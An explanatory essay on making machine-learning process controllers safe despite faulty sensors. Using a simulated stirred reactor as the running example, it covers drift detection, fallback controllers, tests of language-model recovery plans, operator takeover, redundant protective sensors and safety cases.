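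Hindy and colleagues ran two such monitors on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. One tracked the images and the other tracked the plane's estimated position errors. A grainy camera should change only the images, whereas a new airport should change both. Over 100 trials, the monitors took an average of 14.9 steps to detect the degraded camera and 21.7 to detect the new airport, with no false alarms. As in the reactor, the remedies differ, and the team would replace a degraded camera but collect new data and retrain for a new airport.

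This rule may not work in a plant because it assumes that a sensor fault leaves the outputs looking normal. An offset in the reactor's thermocouple changes the coolant valve's position and soon the whole state of the reactor, so both monitors could raise an alarm.

### A drift that never trips the alarm

Many models adapt to slow changes by correcting part of their error at each step. Such a model can follow a drifting sensor so closely that the residual stays small.

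Consider a thermocouple on the reactor's feed line, where no controller acts on its reading. The true temperature is constant, but the reading rises by $d = 0.05$ K per hour. A model predicts the reading each hour and then corrects a fraction $\alpha = 0.1$ of its error. Of each hour's residual, 90% remains at the next hour, and the drift adds another 0.05 K:

$$r_{n+1} = (1-\alpha)\,r_n + d$$

The residual stops growing when the correction equals the drift, at $r = d/\alpha = 0.5$ K.

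| Time | Sensor error | Error in the model's prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.5 K | 0.2 K | 0.3 K |
| 50 hours | 2.5 K | 2.0 K | 0.5 K |
| 400 hours | 20 K | 19.5 K | 0.5 K |

Without noise, an alarm set at 1 K never goes off, although the sensor is 20 K wrong after 400 hours. If the model never adapted, the residual would reach 1 K and trigger the alarm after 20 hours, but every lasting change in the feed would also trigger it.

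One compromise is to adapt the model only to older data. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024), a study of ship motors, adds a lag to its moving correction so that the correction doesn't mask real faults. If the feed-line model corrected itself towards the reading from 24 hours earlier, the sensor's drift of 0.05 K per hour would add another 24 × 0.05, or 1.2 K, to the residual. The residual would then rise towards 1.7 K and trip the alarm. A drift below about 0.03 K per hour would still go undetected.

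CUSUM can also catch a steady residual of 0.5 K. If the residual's normal standard deviation is 0.1 K, then 0.5 K is five standard deviations, and the sum passes the alarm threshold of 8 within two hours. The alarm doesn't show whether the sensor is drifting or the feed is slowly warming, so someone has to compare the thermocouple with an independent measurement to find out.

### How the controller moves the evidence

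If the drifting thermocouple is inside a control loop, even a fixed model of its reading may not reveal the drift, because the PI controller holds the reading at 350 K while the liquid's true temperature changes. *Diagnosis of Fault Modes Masked by Control Loops* (Sconyers, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a general hazard, because a loop that compensates for ordinary disturbances can also mask severe faults.

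The evidence then appears in other measurements. Suppose nearly all the reactant reacts, so the heat released stays at 100 kW. The jacket normally removes this heat at 300 K with the liquid at 350 K, which is 2 kW per kelvin of difference. If the thermocouple starts to read 3 K low, the controller reduces the coolant until the jacket settles at 303 K. The heat balance now gives a liquid temperature of 303 + 50 = 353 K, and the residual is −3 K.

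A recent cleaning could also explain the warmer jacket. If the jacket now transferred 6.4% more heat per kelvin, the liquid would be at 350 K and the thermocouple would be right. Engineers can use the balance to distinguish the two cases only if they know the condition of the jacket, for example from maintenance records.

A plant's overall performance may not reveal a sensor fault. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, simulated a building that increases ventilation when carbon dioxide reaches a limit. At the usual sensor drift, 2.6% of decisions differed from those of a controller that knew the true values. At eight times that drift, 7% did. Carbon dioxide, energy use and comfort hardly changed, so anyone who judged the sensors by those results would have thought them sound. A rolling median of three readings, meant to make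 the controller more robust, raised the disagreement at the usual drift from 2.6% to 6.3%.

### When retraining absorbs the fault

Automatic retraining can build a sensor fault into a model in one step, whereas the adapting model took 400 hours to absorb one. For example, if the reactor's thermocouple starts to read 3 K low, a soft sensor's error may rise and trigger an alarm. The software then retrains the model on recent records, in which a reading of 350 K goes with the reaction rate at 353 K. The error falls and the alarm clears, but the fault is now training-data bias. When a technician repairs the thermocouple, the soft sensor becomes wrong again, just as a model trained on readings with a constant offset does when the sensor is recalibrated.

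*Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) found that retraining every 100 batches reduced errors only marginally, while more frequent retraining helped a model recover much faster from sudden shifts. But a model that adapts faster to recent data also adapts faster to readings from a faulty sensor.

*Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review, lists sensor degradation as a cause of concept drift, alongside new process settings and ageing equipment. It describes running an updated model in parallel with the current one and letting it take over only after validation. This check is useful if the validation data come from an independent instrument or a laboratory, but a model retrained on a faulty thermocouple's readings will pass if it is validated against the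 same thermocouple.

The Coimbra software avoided the problem by stopping its parameter updates as soon as it detected a fault and resuming them only after the sensor was replaced. Readings from faults it misses still enter the model.

Some newer controllers try to adapt to both process changes and sensor faults. Nuchkrua and Boonto (2026), in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees*, simulated a sudden change in a system's dynamics and, separately, a drift in its sensors. Their controller monitors its surprise, a number that grows as an observation becomes less probable under its model. In both cases, surprise rose and the controller recovered by updating its model. The paper gives no detection rates. Because each simulation changed only the dynamics or only the sensors, the results also don't show whether the controller could tell which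 had changed.

ROAM corrects a soft sensor with the help of shift logs and maintenance records, which can contain information the readings lack, such as a note that a technician replaced a pressure sensor the day before. In the mineral-thickener tests, Zong and colleagues included a pressure-sensor offset, a flow-scale error and a delayed pressure signal. ROAM reduced the average error under these faults by 25% for one recurrent network, but slightly increased the already tiny error of an XGBoost model. These figures measure prediction error, not how often ROAM identified the right cause.

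### Learning from corrupted records

A training method might still limit the damage after faulty readings have entered the historian. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that two offline reinforcement learning methods, implicit Q-learning and a version of it designed for corrupted data, lose much of their performance when the recorded observations are wrong. Its remedy favours model parameters that still work well when changed slightly, on the theory that training on corrupted data produces models that work well only at their exact parameter values. This consistently improved both methods on standard benchmarks.

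*ADG* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of neural network that learns to remove noise, to repair the records before training. Its main tests, on simulated robots, corrupt 30% of the data. It also tests small datasets, because earlier work found that corruption does more harm when data are scarce. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) tests conditions closer to those of a plant that retrains its controller, because it corrupts both the original records and the data gathered while the policy continues to learn. It describes that combination as largely unexplored.

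If 30% of the records are corrupted, the other 70% are sound and can be used to detect the bad ones. A drifting thermocouple shifts every record after a certain date in the same direction, so there may be no sound records of recent operation to compare against. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) trains on records with steadily worsening drift and aims to extrapolate the drift to new data, but it assumes that the drift can be separated from the underlying signal. Klymenko's proof shows that this separation is impossible with a single thermocouple and a slow process trend.

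### Adding faults during training

Engineers can also add artificial faults in a simulator, where the true state is known, so that a policy learns to cope with them. In *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026), a policy for simulated walking robots was trained with random faults in the actuators, physics and surroundings. It did better on average than one trained without faults, but worse under certain faults. None of these were sensor faults, so the result is only indirect evidence about them.

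*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) tested sensor failures in simulated navigation tasks. It randomly removed sensors during training and afterwards rejected readings that were too surprising under its model. This combination was the most robust across a variety of failures. Under random noise, it performed as well as a policy trained on that noise.

A policy trained to reject surprising readings may also reject correct readings from a process that has changed. If the reactor's temperature rises by 10 K in a way that never occurred in training, the policy may disregard a real runaway. It can be trained to use the coolant temperature or the reactant concentration to decide, provided the simulator reproduces how those quantities behave in a runaway. If its only measurement comes from one thermocouple, more training cannot supply the information needed to tell a sensor fault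 from a runaway.

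## What should happen once a reading is no longer trusted?

After an alarm casts doubt on the reactor's thermocouple, the coolant valve still needs a setting. The table lists the main responses, roughly in order of how much they disrupt normal operation.

| Response | What must still work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute an estimate | Other sensors and an accurate model | The model is wrong, or its error grows with time |
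| Switch to a policy trained without the sensor | Enough of the other sensors | The fault differs from those in training |
| Widen the safety margins | A reliable upper limit on the sensor's error | The error exceeds that limit, or no safe action remains |
| Hand over to a conventional controller | A sound measurement and a working switch | The fallback uses the same false reading |
| Hand over to operators | Independent gauges, time and practice | Operators see the same false reading, or act too late |
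| Shut down | Shut-off valves and cooling | Heat keeps building up, or losing the plant is itself dangerous |

A plant doesn't have to try these responses in order, because some faults leave less time to act than others. A drift of 1 K per month leaves weeks to arrange a recalibration, but a reading frozen at 345 K makes the PI controller shut the coolant valve within ten minutes.

Engineers call the general aim fault-tolerant control, which *Fault-Tolerant Control of Degrading Systems with On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmed, Quiones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2020) defines as a system's ability to keep operating under faulty conditions, perhaps less well than before but without a catastrophic failure. *Adaptive Compensation for Robotic Joint Failures Using Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes passive from active fault-tolerant control. In the passive form, engineers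 build one controller to withstand a range of faults chosen in advance. In the active form, software diagnoses the fault as it happens and then changes the controller or its inputs.

If engineers expect the thermocouple to read up to 3 K low, a passive remedy is to lower the setpoint permanently from 350 K to 347 K, so that the liquid never settles above 350 K. This needs no diagnosis, but while the thermocouple is accurate, the reaction runs about a fifth slower than it would at 350 K. An active remedy keeps the setpoint at 350 K until software identifies the thermocouple as faulty, so it doesn't slow the reaction in normal operation. But if the liquid warms to 360 K and the software wrongly replaces the reading with 350 K, the controller loses its only sign of the overheating.

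### Doing without the sensor

A sensor fault doesn't change the plant, so the old control rule still works if it is given a good enough substitute for the lost reading. For the reactor, the substitute could be calculated from the heat balance. If 100 kW flows from the liquid to the jacket at 2 kW per kelvin, the liquid must be 50 K hotter than the jacket. But if dirt has reduced the heat transfer to 1.9 kW per kelvin, the true difference is 52.6 K. The substitute is then 2.6 K too low, which is almost as large an error as a 3 K offset in the thermocouple.

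Estimating one reading from others taken at the same moment requires redundant sensing, as *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes about buildings. Without it, the software has to forecast from the last good reading. If the forecast misses 0.2 K of warming per minute, the temperature can rise unnoticed through the 10 K between the setpoint and the 360 K limit in 50 minutes. Engineers can therefore give the substitute reading an expiry time, after which the plant switches to an even more cautious operating state.

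A policy that has trained without a sensor needs no substitute for its reading. The best test on real equipment comes from DIII-D, a tokamak (a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields) in San Diego. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy in a simulator to shape the plasma using 114 magnetic sensors. Each training run hid a random 30% of the sensors by replacing their readings with average values. When the policy was tested in the simulator without the 33 sensors that were out of use at DIII-D, the average error in the plasma's shape was 4.1 cm, compared with 3.4 cm for a policy trained with exactly those sensors missing.

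A policy trained with 10% of the sensors hidden had an error of 5.4 cm. Training with 50% hidden gave a lower average error of 3.9 cm, but the policy lost the intended type of plasma boundary for some target shapes.

The 30% policy then controlled the real machine in two experiments. Staff had checked which sensors were unavailable before each one, so the tests don't show what happens when a sensor fails partway through. In one experiment, a key point on the plasma's boundary was 6.9 cm from its target, compared with 2.8 cm in an independent simulator. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that a constant offset in the machine's magnetic readings may be responsible. If so, the policy could work with 29% of its sensors missing, but a modest error in the remaining readings made its control less accurate.

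This approach also needs redundant sensors. The stirred reactor's policy would have only indirect measurements, such as the jacket temperature, to work from. *Complementary Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Adaptive Control*, a 2020 paper, describes a controller that keeps a small library of dissimilar policies as starting points for relearning after a sudden fault. The controller still has to gather experience on the faulty system before it can adapt, which is hard to justify in a reactor that can run away. Relearning also suits worn equipment better than faulty sensors, because a model that keeps adjusting to false readings learns the sensor's error as if it were the plant's behavior.

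### Widening the margins

If engineers can't remove a sensor's error but know how large it can be, they can keep the plant further from its limits. With a limit of 360 K and an error of at most 3 K, the controller must keep the reading below 357 K. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves a general version of this. It shrinks the region of safe states to allow for errors in the estimated state, so an estimate inside the smaller region guarantees that the true state is inside the original one.

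The proof holds only while the error stays within the assumed limit. A thermocouple that drifts by 1 K per month exceeds a 3 K allowance in the fourth month. The allowance could grow with the drift, but after ten months the highest permitted reading would be 350 K, leaving no room above the normal setpoint. A wider margin therefore mostly provides time for a recalibration.

Margins can also leave the controller without any permissible action. Suppose the liquid also has to stay above 340 K, because in a colder reactor unreacted feed builds up and may later react all at once. One thermocouple reads 358 K and another 342 K. The coolant valve should be at least 60% open if the first is right but at most 45% open if the second is right, so no opening is safe in both cases. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (2024) describes this problem for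 robots, where faults can distort the estimated states so much that no single action meets every safety condition. Its remedy is to train the safety function so that one action can meet them all. In the reactor, stopping the feed would remove the conflict because no more unreacted feed could build up.

### Handing over to a conventional controller

The standard design for this step is the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts as an unverified complex controller, a verified safety controller, and a monitor that switches to the safety controller when a violation is imminent. In the reactor, the learned policy would be the complex controller, and the old PI controller might be the safety controller.

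The monitor needs a rule for when to switch. In the version that *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes, engineers calculate a region from which the safety controller can always bring the plant back, and the switch happens as the state nears its edge. With temperature alone, let $x$ be the number of kelvin above or below 350 K, and let the region be

$$\frac{x^2}{100} < 1$$

When the true temperature is 361 K, the left side is 1.21, so the safety controller should already have taken over. If the thermocouple reads 3 K low, the monitor uses 358 K, gets 0.64 and leaves the learned policy in control. If the reading is frozen at 345 K, the result stays at 0.25 however hot the liquid becomes.

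Even a prompt switch to the backup controller may not help, because both controllers usually receive the same sensor data, as *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) explains. A PI controller that takes over with a thermocouple reading 20 K low will steer the reactor to 370 K. The original Simplex design doesn't protect against a bad thermocouple, since it covers only faults in the complex controller, according to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*.

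A more recent design has the same gap. In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) use the critic's score to choose at every step between a learned policy and a fallback. They prove that if the fallback alone would bring the system to a target region and keep it there, the combination will too, and they tested the method in four simulated tasks. The proof treats the state as known. If a thermocouple read 3 K low, the proof would apply to the reading of 350 K, while the liquid was actually at 353 K. The proof also concerns where the system ends up, and Malaniya and colleagues state that their method does not detect or prevent violations of limits along the way.

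The fallback for an untrusted temperature reading needs its own thermocouple, or an action that doesn't depend on temperature. Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre as its backup. A reactor's equivalent might be to stop the feed and set the coolant valve to 80%. The trigger for that action can't depend on the suspect reading either.

Handing control to the fallback adds a smaller risk. Suppose the learned policy holds the valve at 55% and the reading is exactly 350 K. A PI controller starting with an empty integral term would command 40%, cutting the cooling abruptly. Engineers avoid this by starting the accumulated error at 37.5 K-minutes, which adds the other 15 percentage points. But if a false reading led the policy to choose 55%, the fallback will start at that same wrong setting.

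A conventional fallback may be less robust than the learned controller it replaces. In *Comparison of Model Predictive and Reinforcement Learning Methods for Fault Tolerant Control*, Ahmed, Khorasgani and Biswas (2020) simulated the fuel tanks of a cargo plane and found that learned controllers handled persistent faults and varying sensor noise better than model predictive control did. The best argument for a conventional fallback is that engineers can predict what it will do.

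Handover is simplest where the conventional controller has kept running throughout. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that in the Trane cooling trials the learned controller only adjusted the setpoints of a trusted controller. Falling back in such a plant means restoring the usual setpoints, although the local control loops still need sound readings to hold them.

### Recovery plans from language models

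Classical fault-tolerant control works from a list of faults that engineers anticipated. For other faults, operators work out a response from the alarms, diagrams and procedures. *From Detection to Action*, by Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), tests whether language models can do part of that job.

Conventional software detects the fault. One language model then chooses which operating state the plant should move to, and a second proposes the valve commands or setpoints. Both receive relevant extracts from a database of the plant's equipment, operating states and limits. A simulator runs the proposal, and fixed rules check the result against the plant's limits. If the proposal fails, the models receive the reason and try again. If they run out of attempts or time, a safety fallback takes over.

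The team tested two small OpenAI models, both much less capable than those available in late 2026, on a simulated mixing plant and a simulated stirred reactor. The table shows how many runs out of ten succeeded with a model's own proposal. In the reactor tests, runs that ended in the fallback count as failures even if the plant stayed safe.

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
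| Mixing: pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing: weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing: clogging | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing: sensor fault | 10 | 6 |
| Reactor: fouling | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

The paper's totals for the mixing plant, 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, are ten runs higher than the sums of these rows, apparently because they include the fault-free runs. The successful reactor plans were sensible. When fouling caused the temperature to keep rising even with the cooling at full capacity, the model reduced the feed, which released less heat but also lowered production. A run took 33 to 52 seconds on average, depending on the plant and model, which is fast enough for a reactor that warms by 1 K per minute but too slow for a process that needs a response within milliseconds.

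The evidence is thinner for untrusted readings. The only sensor fault tested was in the mixing plant, where GPT-4o-mini often chose a bypass when the normal route still worked. In all tests, the software gave the models the fault's location. Finding that location is the hard part when a faulty thermocouple and a runaway reaction produce the same reading. The simulator can only test faults that someone has modelled, and if it starts from the plant's current readings, its check will use any false temperature among them. For example, if the liquid starts 3 K warmer than its reading, a plan that peaks at 358 K in the simulation would pass a 360 K limit, but the real liquid might exceed it.

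A companion paper, *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), advises against using language models where a rule base already covers the problem or the range of faults is narrow, and describes classical methods as indispensable for anticipated faults. The models never have authority to act, and they remain subordinate to the plant's interlocks and safety instrumented system. That restriction seems right, since the models relied heavily on the checks. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, needed about two corrections per run to deal with the stuck cooling valve.

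### Can operators take over?

Plans for automatic control often end with a person taking over, but at many plants it may be unclear whether this would work. In a survey published in November 2026, the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, asked 696 industrial security practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production by hand, without central control, for more than 48 hours. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 15% said they were fully capable and 34% partly capable, while 40% did not know.

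*Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that these answers are self-assessments about the aftermath of a cyberattack, and that the survey was sponsored by seven vendors, several of which sell monitoring tools for industrial networks. Losing one thermocouple is a much smaller problem than losing central control of a whole site for two days, because an operator may only need to hold one valve steady until a technician arrives. The 15% is therefore a poor estimate of how many plants could cope with a sensor fault. The 40% is more informative, because a plant that has never tried manual operation won't know how its operators would manage a single loop either. Hinton also reports that 16% of respondents had never formally tested their resilience plans, and only 29% tested them at least once a year.

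There is less evidence on whether automation erodes operators' skills. In the same survey, 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or put operations at severe risk, and only 5% reported no such dependence. This shows that a few people hold the knowledge, but not that the others lost it. Still, when a controller runs a loop for years, operators get few chances to practise running it themselves. Only 58% of security leaders in a separate SANS survey required plant managers and frontline staff to attend incident exercises.

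Practice at manual control doesn't help an operator who has no trustworthy measurement. Switching the reactor's loop to manual lets the operator move the valve, but the screen still shows the same false temperature. At Texas City and Buncefield, experienced people were in charge, and a level reading misled them for hours. An operator taking over needs a gauge that uses a different sensor, or a calculation such as the tank's inflow minus its outflow.

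The operator also has little time to respond. If the liquid warms by 1 K per minute from 350 K, the protective system shuts off the feed after 15 minutes. An operator who needs five minutes to notice the alarm and five to find the cause has five minutes left to restore cooling. A learned controller that hides the early signs by compensating for them leaves even less time.

### Is shutdown always safe?

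Stopping is the right last resort for most fixed plants, but it doesn't make them safe immediately. When the reactor's feed shuts off at 365 K, the reactant already in the vessel keeps reacting. If it contains enough energy to warm the liquid by another 30 K and the coolant valve is stuck shut, the temperature could still reach 395 K. The shutdown therefore has to include cooling as well as closing the feed valve. Each shutdown also leads to another start-up, which can be dangerous too, as when the Texas City tower overflowed during a restart.

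In some systems, shutting down is a hazard. *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, a 2026 study by Montana, Jacobs and colleagues at the University of Sheffield and Rolls-Royce, concerns a submarine whose reactor loses a coolant pump. The standard response is to stop the reactor by dropping the control rods. This is safe for the reactor, but the vessel loses its main source of power, possibly while submerged. The alternative is to keep the reactor running at reduced power and rely on natural circulation, in which hot water rises and cooler water sinks without a pump.

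The team simulated a simplified cooling loop with two legs, each with four electric heaters standing in for the reactor. A learned policy switched the heaters on and off. It earned a point for every heater that was on and lost points whenever the water exceeded a temperature limit. Natural circulation depends on gravity, so tilting the vessel changes the flow, and without control a tilt could push the temperature over the limit. The policy kept the water below the limit from a range of starting temperatures and angles. It also turned off more heaters when the team weakened a heat exchanger.

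The policy relies on only one temperature measurement in each leg. During training, the team added errors of up to 1 K to the readings, chosen to make the best action as unclear as possible. After an initial transient, the trained policy kept the water below the limit with errors of 4 K, but not with larger ones. A policy trained without such errors got worse faster as the errors grew. The team did not test a missing reading. If one were missing, the other leg's sensor would be a poor substitute, because the two legs behave differently when the vessel is tilted.

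Montana and colleagues assume that a shutdown is dangerous and do not measure the danger. They also do not compare the policy with a conventional controller. Their simulation is less demanding than a real reactor, because its heater produces no heat once it is off, while a reactor goes on producing heat after the control rods drop. The study doesn't establish that a learned policy should run a submarine reactor. The case still refutes the general claim that stopping is safe, since that depends on what else relies on the plant. The same question arises for a power station that supplies a hospital, or a cooling plant that serves a hazardous process.

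### Why the protective system needs its own sensors

If the reactor's safety instrumented system shared the controller's thermocouple and that thermocouple read 20 K low, the same fault could make the controller overheat the liquid and also prevent the safety system from shutting off the feed. The liquid could reach 370 K while the safety system received a reading of 350 K.

Suppose the controller's thermocouple develops such a fault once in ten years, and a separate protective thermocouple is out of order 1% of the time. If the two fail independently, both will be faulty at once 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times per year, or once in 1,000 years. If the controller and the protective system share one thermocouple, the fault affects both once in ten years.

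Many protective systems go further and use three sensors, acting when at least two show a dangerous value. If each sensor fails to show it with probability $p = 0.01$, independently of the others, the vote fails when two or three sensors fail:

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 0.0003$$

That is more than 30 times better than one sensor. But the sensors may share a cause of failure, such as a bad batch, a calibration mistake or corrosive gas. If 5% of failures affect all three sensors at once, they add 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005, to the probability of failure, which is more than all the independent failures contribute. Using five identical sensors with a three-out-of-five vote would cut the contribution from independent failures to about 0.00001 but would not reduce the 0.0005 from shared causes.

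The 5% is an illustrative assumption, and the real share depends on the sensors and how staff maintain them. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that using different types of sensor reduces shared failures. In a closed reactor whose pressure rises with temperature, a pressure sensor could replace one of the three thermocouples. A calibration mistake that affected both remaining thermocouples would still defeat a two-out-of-three vote, so engineers might let the pressure sensor trigger the shut-off alone, though this would cause more false shutdowns.

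The protective system also needs a rule for its own untrusted readings. Suppose technicians remove one of the three thermocouples for repair. If the system still requires two sensors to agree, a failure of either remaining one disables it, with a probability of about 0.02. If either one can trigger the shut-off, the system is disabled only when both fail, with a probability of 0.0001 plus the probability of a shared failure. The second rule roughly doubles the false shutdowns compared with a single sensor, which is usually acceptable for a few days in a chemical plant but might not be in a submarine.

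## How could anyone show that such a controller is safe enough?

Serious accidents are so rare that even years of operation without one prove little about whether a learned controller is safe. Engineers therefore combine several kinds of partial evidence. For the strongest guarantee, they rely on a protective system that is simple enough to analyse.

### What a clean record proves

In the simulated reactor start-ups, the controller with the strong uncertainty penalty had no failures in 15 runs. If a controller fails with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of 15 clean runs is $(1-p)^{15}$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 18%. The result rules out failure rates above about 18% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower ones. A controller that failed in one start-up out of ten would pass the same test about a fifth of the time.

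For a plant that runs continuously, let $\lambda$ be the number of dangerous failures per hour. The chance of no failures in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which falls to 5% when

$$T \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

Showing that $\lambda$ is below one per million hours requires running the plant for three million hours, or about 340 years, without a dangerous failure. A single failure raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours. A hundred identical reactors could accumulate three million hours in three and a half years, but only if they all run the same controller and operate under the conditions it will face later.

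Retraining weakens even that evidence. In the Trane cooling trials, the team retrained the networks every day, so strictly speaking each day's record belongs to a different controller. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies, warns that continued learning undermines validation because the system's behaviour drifts away from what engineers tested.

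Machine-learning researchers usually work with far higher error rates than safety engineers accept. Using figures from the end of 2024, the National Academies contrast a leading image classifier, which was right 97.0% of the time on a standard test, with a common target for safety-critical systems of one error in a billion decisions. Even a classifier that was right 99.99% of the time would miss that target by a factor of 100,000. A controller that acts every three minutes, like the one in Darmstadt, makes about 175,000 decisions a year. At a 3% error rate it would make about 14 errors a day, and at the target rate it would make about one error every 5,700 years.

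The comparison is loose, because many wrong valve settings do no harm before the next reading corrects them. Thomas Dietterich, a member of the committee behind the report, offers a more useful contrast: machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case (quoted in Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). The National Academies conclude that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap. The whole system has to meet the target, with safeguards that compensate for the learned component's errors.

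### Injecting faults on purpose

Engineers can test for sensor faults without waiting for a sensor to fail. In fault injection, they deliberately falsify a reading and watch how the controller, its fault detector and its fallback respond.

Suppose the reading from the reactor's thermocouple freezes once in ten years. In the plant, 300 such faults would take 3,000 years to occur, but a simulator can produce them in a day, at different temperatures and feed rates. If the liquid stays below 365 K in all 300 tests, the probability that a frozen reading leads to overheating is below 1%, at 95% confidence. Frozen readings would then overheat the reactor less than once in 1,000 years on average.

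That figure depends on the assumed fault rate, which can be badly wrong. The gauge at Buncefield stuck about once a week. If the thermocouple stuck as often, the 1% limit would allow an overheating about every two years.

The number of tests also grows quickly. With 20 sensors, six kinds of fault, five sizes of each and ten operating conditions, there are 6,000 single-fault tests. Testing every pair of faulty sensors takes about 1.7 million more, which is feasible only with a fast simulator. The simulator must also be accurate at temperatures the plant has rarely or never reached. Fault injection covers only the faults someone thought of. For example, few engineers would have thought to test Buncefield's high-level switch with its padlock missing.

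### Testing by operating region

Pooling test results can hide conditions in which the controller is weak. Suppose the reactor's controller passes 300 simulated tests, 290 with normal cooling water and 10 with the warm water of a heatwave. Together, the tests put an upper limit of 1% on the failure probability, but only for that mixture of conditions. Based on the ten heatwave tests alone, the failure probability in a heatwave could be as high as 26%.

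The remedy is to test each region separately and report the worst result. The National Academies describe a learned drone-racing controller that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily beat it. Testing only on the original track would not have revealed this weakness.

With ten regions, the reactor's engineers would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show, with 95% confidence for each region, that the failure probability there is at most 1%. Ten such results leave up to a 40% chance that at least one limit is wrong, so a claim about all ten at once needs still more tests. Choosing the regions is harder, because no region will represent a new feedstock if nobody knows that it matters.

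### Running in shadow mode

In shadow mode, the learned controller receives the plant's live readings and calculates its actions, but software only records those actions while the old controller operates the valves. This exposes the learned controller to the plant's real noise, dropouts and drift without risk to the plant. Engineers can examine every moment when it would have acted very differently from the old controller.

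However, the plant responds only to the old controller. Suppose the PI controller sets the coolant valve to 40% and the learned controller would set it to 38%. In the simplified plant where each percentage point cools the liquid by 0.5 K, the liquid would settle 1 K warmer under the learned controller, which would then have to make its later decisions at 351 K. In shadow mode the liquid stays at 350 K, so the test doesn't show what those decisions would be.

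Shadow mode can also distort a controller's memory. The learned controller's commands have no effect in this mode, so if it aims for 347 K while the plant stays at 350 K, its accumulated error grows by 180 kelvin-minutes every hour. Engineers have to reset such totals before they connect the controller to the valves.

Shadow mode therefore suits the middle of a testing programme. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners recommend starting on dedicated test equipment, then moving to realistic systems outside production, including some with real hardware in the loop. They recommend moving the AI into production for further tests only after enough testing on those systems.

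### Limiting what the controller can do

A fixed limit on the output applies no matter what the policy computes. For example, a few lines of ordinary code can keep the reactor's coolant valve between 30% and 80% open. An engineer can read those lines and prove that no false temperature reading will shut the valve.

However, the proof covers only the valve's opening, not the liquid's temperature. Suppose unusually reactive feed requires a 60% opening, but a false reading leads the policy to hold the valve at 30%. In the simplified plant, the liquid would settle 15 K too warm, at 365 K, where the protective system shuts off the feed. A real reactor would warm further because the reaction speeds up with heat. Raising the minimum opening to 50% would help, but it would leave the liquid 5 K too cold on an ordinary day, when the right opening is 40%. A limit that changes with the measured temperature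 avoids this compromise but depends on the thermocouple again.

Engineers can also try to prove limits on the network itself. Verification software takes a range of inputs and calculates the range of possible outputs, layer by layer. Let $d$ be the reading minus 350 K, and suppose a small network computes

$$u = 40 + 4\max(0,d) + 4\max(0,-d)$$

If $d$ can lie anywhere between −10 and 10, each of the two maxima can reach 10, so a simple calculation gives an output between 40% and 120%. The true range is 40% to 80%, because the two maxima can't both be 10 at once. More careful methods remove such false alarms, but they need more computation as the network gets larger.

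The National Academies report progress in verifying neural networks but call for research to make the methods work at larger scale. They also note that the complexity of most robotics problems limits the use of formal guardrails. Verification may be more practical for a single valve loop, which is much simpler than a robot. A policy that reads dozens of sensors across a whole plant is closer to a robot in complexity.

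### Building a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. It starts from a claim such as "the reactor will have a runaway reaction less than once in 10,000 years" and divides it into smaller claims that engineers can support with tests or calculations.

The most convincing safety case for a learned controller relies little on the controller itself. The frequency of runaways is the number of times per year the controller pushes the liquid to 365 K, multiplied by the probability that the protective system fails to respond each time. The table shows three combinations that give one runaway in 10,000 years.

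| Controller pushes the reactor to 365 K | Clean running needed to show this | Permitted failures of the protective system |
|---|---|---|
| Less than once a year | 3 years | 1 in 10,000 |
| Less than once in 10 years | 30 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| Less than once in 100 years | 300 years | 1 in 100 |

One plant could complete only the first row's controller test in a reasonable time. In that row, safety depends mostly on the protective system, which is easier to assess because it has a few sensors, a fixed rule and a valve that technicians can test at regular intervals.

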